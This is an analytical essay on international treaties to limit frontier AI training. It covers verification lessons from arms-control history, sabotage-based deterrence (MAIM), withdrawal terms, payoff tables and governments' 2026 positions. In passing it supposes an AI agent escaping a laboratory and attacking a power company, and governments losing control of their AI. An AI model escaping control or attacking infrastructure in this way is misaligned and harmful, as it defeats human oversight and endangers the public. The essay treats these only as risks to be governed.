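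In the Soviet case, detection failed. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that employed perhaps 40,000 people. Anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after scientists began to defect in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. The MIRI draft offers whistleblowers and their families protection and asylum for this reason. A secret AI project might need far fewer people, and so have fewer potential whistleblowers.

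Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but kept using chemical weapons. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW identified the Syrian government as responsible for several attacks. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and later that year Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation. Western countries responded with missile strikes in 2017 and 2018. The OPCW's members also gave its staff the power to name attackers, and in 2021 suspended Syria's voting rights. None of these measures needed the Security Council's approval, but the suspension came four years after the vetoes and did Syria little harm.

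The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has worked much better. No country has left it. In 2018 scientists who sample the air reported unexpected emissions of one banned gas, and in 2019 others traced about half of them to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Manufacturers had affordable substitutes, so cheating gained them little, and the protocol's trade restrictions made it costly to stay outside. Secret AI training could bring a much larger gain, and air sampling can't detect it.

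The NPT falls in between. Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear powers, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. The world has survived those four exceptions, but they think a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, in which case a treaty only as successful as the NPT would not be good enough.

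### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Even without a treaty, states might sabotage each other's AI projects. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the threat of nuclear retaliation. Under MAIM, a state would disrupt a rival's project before it produced a superintelligence. It might begin by spying and secretly corrupting a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. If each side expected this, neither would gain by racing ahead.

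Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to agree on the steps of escalation, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. Their main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems conduct AI research without people. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a regime of this kind as a possible default. For the regime to be stable, each side would need a good view of the other's projects and the means to sabotage them, and governments could deliberately improve both.

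MIRI's essay objects that this red line comes too late and is hard to see. AI systems are taking over research gradually, so a government could keep automating a little more without any single step justifying an attack. Sabotage may also cause only a delay, because developers can restart training from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. The essay argues for setting the limits earlier, on chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to watch.

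The penalty may also be too small. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a country that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, *L* in the deterrence formula is close to zero, and only near-certain sabotage would deter. Threatening to attack other targets would raise both *L* and the danger of war.

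Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on how countries could misjudge a rival's progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was close to superintelligence. They might also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms, as many missed DeepSeek's progress before January 2025. Each side, knowing that the other might attack out of fear, would have a reason to attack first. If two countries each had a 3% chance a year of launching a mistaken attack, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

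*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would depend on missiles alone if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. Attacks can also cause inspectors to lose access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. A country that fears permanent domination will consider sabotage anyway, so it is safer to discuss the limits in advance. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact red lines. For example, no rival has destroyed the American power grid, although the United States has never specified which cyberattacks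 would bring nuclear retaliation. Finally, they see the threat of sabotage as a reason for governments to accept inspections.

This is a good case for talks between rivals, but it does not show that sabotage would succeed or that a nuclear power would accept an attack without retaliating. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have suggested less aggressive approaches. Mazarr favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war (*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*). Their strategy does not try to slow AI, so it would do little to stop a country losing control of its own AI systems.

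### Leaving the agreement

A government may also leave the agreement openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how earlier treaties deal with withdrawal. The table shows some of these treaties.

| Treaty | Notice required | Use of the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| NPT, 1968 | Three months | North Korea left in 2003, though many states dispute it |
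| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Three months | None |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | One year, after the first four years | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate, 2015 | One year, after the first three years | The United States gave notice twice |

(Finke gives six months for the NPT, but the treaty specifies three.) An empty last column doesn't prove compliance, since the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention without ever leaving it.

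Finke recommends that an AI treaty allow members to withdraw only after extraordinary events, and with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to match the treaty's leading members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a member usually can't leave a treaty that has no such clause unless the others consent.

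The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice to withdraw, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Protective actions could still follow if it later tried to build superintelligence. Finke's plan has no such requirement. On the first day after an exit took effect, a site the size of New Carlisle could perform 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 60 times the MIRI draft's limit.

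Finke worries that a treaty without a realistic exit will deter governments from joining or push them to cheat, while MIRI worries that one departure will restart the race. MIRI's version is safer if the departing country is small, but nobody could make the United States or China surrender its chips without risking a major war.

### Relaxing the limits

None of the treaties Finke examined sets out criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. An AI treaty would need such criteria, because its members would be giving up large economic benefits and would want to know when they could resume development. Finke proposes fixed limits on training for the first five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limits, and the members would then have to approve those conditions. They would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and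 severe social disruption. The computing limit could later rise gradually, each time developers met another condition.

It is hard to find conditions for relaxing the restrictions that are both meaningful and easy to check. A date is easy to check but provides no evidence of safety. Years without a serious AI accident would be weak evidence, because the restricted systems would be less capable than the ones developers wanted to build. Someone who opposed relaxation could also cause an accident deliberately. A council of experts could weigh all the evidence, but governments might disagree with it about which risks mattered most.

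Technical tests would be more specific. Members might require that no attacker could make a capable model produce dangerous instructions, or that researchers could explain its outputs in terms of the concepts it uses internally. Finke describes a safety system that withstood about 3,000 hours of attempts to find one method that defeated it on all ten test questions. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such a method within five days. A treaty would therefore have to specify how long a test lasts and who may take part.

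If the members can't agree, Finke's plan would let them extend the first period by two years or let the treaty end. If an extension needs everyone's consent, any member that wants to resume the race can end the treaty by refusing. Developers who expected this could stockpile chips in advance. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 98 times as large after five years.

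The MIRI draft, by contrast, has no end date, and its limits stay in force until the Executive Council agrees to change them. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the limits until there is a years-long record of success in alignment research, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. All members would meet every three years to review the agreement, but the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely, even if every other member believed it was safe to lift them.

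## Whether the United States, China and other states would join

Rules about leaving an agreement are useful only if the United States and China join it first. How much they would give up by joining depends on the agreement's design. An agency that certified national licensing would require little of either country, while a halt like the one in the MIRI draft would end America's lead and China's hope of overtaking it.

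### What each side would give up and gain

Under the MIRI draft, the United States would give up the better models that its companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build, and would have to let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. In return, it could check that China had also stopped building better models. It would keep most of the world's AI chips, though under supervision.

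China would give up its chance to catch up with the United States and would expose its chip industry to American inspectors. But it would have an equal vote on the Executive Council, although it has only about a seventh of the American computing power. It might also find advanced chips easier to buy, since members could normally sell them to each other. A halt therefore benefits the country that is behind more than the leading country, unless the leading country fears losing control of its own AI.

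Most other countries would give up the right to build frontier models, which they could not afford to build anyway. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate over the cost of monitoring outsiders, which is large relative to their economies. It suggests that richer members share the cost and offer access to their computing clusters for beneficial uses, though the draft treaty does not guarantee this. Companies have the most direct reason to object, because competitors in countries outside the agreement could undercut them. MIRI expects companies to lobby their governments against joining.

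### How beliefs about danger change the race

According to Scher and colleagues, developers who fear a catastrophe but keep racing are stuck in a collective action problem, in which each does what seems best for itself and all end up worse off. Whether governments are in the same position depends on how dangerous they think the race is.

Suppose that the country that wins the race gains 10 and its rival loses 10, that each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and that each gets zero if both stop. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the expected gains and losses from the race cancel out, but haste makes a catastrophe 1.5 times as likely as when only one races. In the first table, the chance of catastrophe is 1% if one country races and 1.5% if both do. Each cell gives the American result, then the Chinese one.

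| Chance of catastrophe 1% | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 0, 0 | −10.9, 8.9 |
| **United States races** | 8.9, −10.9 | −1.5, −1.5 |

A country that races alone has a 99% chance of gaining 10 and a 1% chance of losing 100, so it can expect to gain 8.9, compared with zero if both countries stop. If its rival races, it can expect to lose 1.5 by racing and 10.9 by stopping. Racing is the better choice in both cases, so both countries race, although both would prefer that neither did.

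The second table changes only the chance of catastrophe, to 10% if one country races and 15% if both do.

| Chance of catastrophe 10% | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 0, 0 | −19, −1 |
| **United States races** | −1, −19 | −15, −15 |

Now each country prefers to stop if the other stops, because even certain victory isn't worth the risk, but it still prefers to race if the other races. An American president who accepted these numbers would stop only if at least 80% confident that China would stop too, which is why verification is so valuable here. In the first table, even perfect verification would achieve nothing by itself, because each side would race even if it knew the other had stopped, so the treaty would also need a penalty of more than 8.9 for racing alone.

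With these payoffs, the first situation changes to the second when the chance of catastrophe from a single racer passes 1/11, or about 9%. Above 1/6, or about 17%, a country should stop racing regardless of what its rival does. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, the first threshold would fall to about 1%. However, both governments have to be convinced that the risk is high enough. If China believed the risk was 10% and the United States believed it was 1%, the United States would race, and China, expecting this, would race too.

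Experts disagree enough to support either table. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The question was about advanced AI in general, so a government would still have to judge how much of the risk came from racing.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over atomic energy in 1946. In January, the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to create an Atomic Energy Commission. In March, a group led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own or control uranium mines, refineries and the reactors that make plutonium. The group doubted that inspectors could reliably detect weapons work in nationally owned plants. Under its plan, only the authority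 could legally do the dangerous work, so any national project to do it would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented a revised version to the Commission on 14 June. The United States offered to stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its knowledge. Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto that punishment.

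The order of concessions was the first obstacle. The United States had about nine bombs and would give them up only once the control system was working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and halt its own project while the United States kept its monopoly. Five days after the American proposal, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, and work out controls separately. The Americans would then have disarmed with no way to check for a secret Soviet project. On 1 July, while the talks continued, the United States tested a bomb at Bikini Atoll.

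Inspection was another obstacle. Soviet leaders saw foreign ownership of mines and free movement of inspectors as a threat to their sovereignty and a cover for spying. In 1947 they offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but the Americans thought these would miss hidden plants. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto, because the United States could usually count on a majority at the UN. The Commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

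Historians still disagree about whether any version could have succeeded, since Stalin may have been determined to have a bomb regardless. The dispute over the order of steps would be easier to settle for AI, because both countries already have advanced models and could stop on the same day. But if the agreement collapsed, the United States would restart with about seven times as many chips as China, so Chinese negotiators might see the same unfairness that Gromyko did. Sealed audit rooms and hashes could reduce the spying problem. The MIRI draft avoids the fight over the veto by giving one to both countries, but this makes it nearly impossible to punish either.

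### What governments said in late 2026

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). Trump compared warnings about AI to what he considers failed predictions about the climate. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he also promised not to stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". Fox News quoted him as saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to Stan's *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The first table covers the case of a leader who believes that the prize is decisive and the danger is small.

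The next day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) records. He offered allies a share in the benefits instead.

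Trump softened his tone in November. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*). The softer tone leaves room for a limited deal with China, but not for a UN agency with power over American companies.

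China uses the language of global governance much more readily. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also called for open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies. Its authorities had released a third version of their AI safety framework on 14 September, updating the risk classification and recommended countermeasures, according to Zhang's *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026).

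Official Chinese writing also expresses more alarm than before. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay that describes an intelligence explosion as a possible threat to human survival. This suggests that some Chinese officials may be moving towards the second table. But China has not publicly offered to cap its training runs or admit foreign inspectors, and the World AI Cooperation Organization that it founded has no power to require either.

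Other members of the Council disagreed about who should make the rules. Xinhua reported that France wanted countries to write them together within the UN, while Russia wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards.

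The strongest call for an institution came from a group of mostly smaller powers. On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement, listed on the Finnish president's website as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed capability thresholds, but it did not commit anyone to building one. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the Netherlands, but neither the United States nor China. Others could still sign, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

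### The talks between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two sides' wording of the agreement, which is almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". The dialogue is for exchanging "views on risks and benefits". Neither text mentions inspections or limits on AI.

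The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, American officials could explain the escape before China concluded that the attack was deliberate. That would help only if the Americans knew about the escape and China believed them.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements,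 and an unwritten promise is hard to verify and open to reinterpretation.

### What the companies asked for

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, addressed the Security Council on 23 September. Altman asked for common standards "so countries can compare evidence, verify compliance" and share an understanding of what is happening, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). He also wanted fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing newly discovered vulnerabilities.

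Amodei went a little further, proposing to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and to build systems that would let states "verify each other's commitments". In the reported remarks, neither he nor Altman asked for a new agency, though in 2023 Altman had wanted one like the IAEA. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for mandatory sharing of the full records of what AI agents do and for more open-source AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Chinese developers had also been due to speak, but Xinhua names none among the speakers.

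More than 1,100 people at AI companies had already asked for more than standards. In an open letter of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would make a treaty possible, but the signatories did not ask for one.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September and set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposes new American laws that would let the government block risky training runs and might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that companies shape for their own benefit.

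Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company can't slow AI development much while its competitors continue.

| Who | What they asked for or accepted | An agency or treaty? |
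|---|---|---|
| United States | Talks with China, an incident channel, unspecified guardrails | Rejects global governance |
| China | Shared governance, open-source cooperation, human control | Favours common rules, but has offered no limits or inspections |
| 20 countries and the European Commission | Common standards, incident reports, independent testing | Would explore an institution that enables verification |
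| France | Common rules made within the UN | Wants a global mechanism, with few details |
| United Kingdom | One set of global standards | Standards only |
| Russia | National controls | No |
| Altman | Common standards and incident reports | Standards only |
| Amodei | Standards, verification, new American laws | Narrow agreements, but no agency |
| Employees' letter | An international effort on tools for pacing AI | Neither, though the tools could support a treaty |

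### The leverage of smaller states

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. A few small states also control things that AI developers need, which gives them power that attention alone does not. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is based in the Netherlands, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory. If the Dutch government refused to license new machines, the United States and China would both have trouble building new chip factories, although existing ones would keep running for some time.

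The Netherlands would find it hard to use this power against the United States, because ASML's machines contain American technology and the Dutch rely on American military protection. South Korea is in a similar position, and was not an original signatory of the September statement. These countries are more able to influence the terms of a deal that Washington already wants than to persuade it to seek one.

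Large markets are another source of leverage. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urges every country to license AI and exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Exclusion from the European Union could be expensive for a developer, but a small country might lose more than the developer it excluded. A developer could also choose to leave even a large market rather than comply.

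Smaller states could also write a treaty without the superpowers. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, and none has given up its weapons because of it. A similar AI treaty might strengthen a norm and let members coordinate their market rules, but it would not stop an American or Chinese training run.

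### Campaigns for a ban, and public opinion

Some campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who founded the lobbying group ControlAI, urges them to act before "another warning shot". By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported ControlAI's campaign, though their statement asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, not a ban. They can press ministers, but most of them do not control the government's agenda, and Britain could not impose a ban on other countries.

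The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for it. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which three organisations issued during the General Assembly, more narrowly urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement. An earlier campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but they had not done so as of early December.

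Polls suggest that American voters would accept strict rules. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64% said developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

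These results are weaker evidence for a treaty than they look. A campaign group commissioned the first survey, and the 64% figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who might be satisfied by a good safety test. Americans were not asked in either case to accept Chinese inspectors or a fall in the stock market. They also don't represent the public elsewhere. In an Ipsos survey cited in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans.

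### Whether a coalition could succeed without everyone

A common objection to any halt is that a country outside it will build superintelligence first. MIRI replies that a coalition needs only the countries that control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. Outsiders cut off from new chips would find it extremely hard to copy the supply chain, and their existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would also fund displaced AI researchers' move into safer research, which would make those researchers more expensive for outsiders to hire.

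The agreement could begin without every country, but MIRI regards the United States and China as essential and wants every country with a very large number of advanced chips to join. About 82% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and China since 2022. If they hold the same share of today's roughly 35 million H100-equivalents, about 6 million would be in other countries when the agreement began.

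If one country outside the coalition had 1% of the world's stock, or 350,000 H100-equivalents, in a large data centre, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three days. With 0.01%, or 3,500, the same run would take about 11 months. Many countries would share the outside stock, and perhaps none would have enough chips in one place to finish such a run quickly. But the coalition would need to bring in, within months, nearly every country with a large data centre, because the chips outside it would take years to wear out.

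MIRI's claim is therefore plausible for small countries with few chips, but much less plausible for a medium-sized power that already has many. MIRI expects trade, access to technology and, if necessary, sanctions to persuade such countries to join, since most of them depend heavily on the United States or China. It also warns that algorithmic progress outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, though it thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to do this.

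### In stages or after a crisis

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and recommend reaching the agreement in stages. MIRI's outline begins with transparency and confidence-building measures while researchers develop verification methods, then gradually adds binding commitments. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could be a first step. Next, the two governments might declare their largest data centres and let inspectors test equipment at one site in each country. They could then briefly freeze the size of training runs before agreeing on permanent limits.

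This order would avoid the deadlock of 1946, because each side could see the other keep a small promise before making a larger one. Its weakness is delay. If the final stage took two years to reach and algorithms became three to six times as efficient each year, a training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then achieve what now takes between 9 × 10²⁴ and 3.6 × 10²⁵. Governments might also stop at the easy early stages and present a hotline as a solution to the problem.

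A crisis can produce an agreement much faster. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, agreed on a hotline the following June and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents in five months, but took eight years to adopt one on the safety of nuclear power stations. The Baruch Plan failed even though the bombing of Hiroshima was a greater shock than the Cuban crisis or Chernobyl.

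The AI incidents of summer 2026 fit this pattern so far. They helped bring about a Security Council meeting, a joint statement and an incident channel, but no restrictions on development. A worse incident might change the leaders' beliefs enough to move them from the first payoff table to the second. It might also convince each government that it needed stronger AI for its own defence, or be so severe that no government could respond. Liberia's ambassador made a related argument, telling the Council it could not wait for a collapse before organising a collective defence.

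Preparation would make either route more likely to work. Governments could draft the limits, test the inspection equipment and choose the capability thresholds that would trigger an emergency meeting, all before agreeing to a halt. If a crisis then made them willing to halt, they could act within weeks. Without this preparation, they would have to rely on each other's promises for months or years while engineers developed ways to check compliance.
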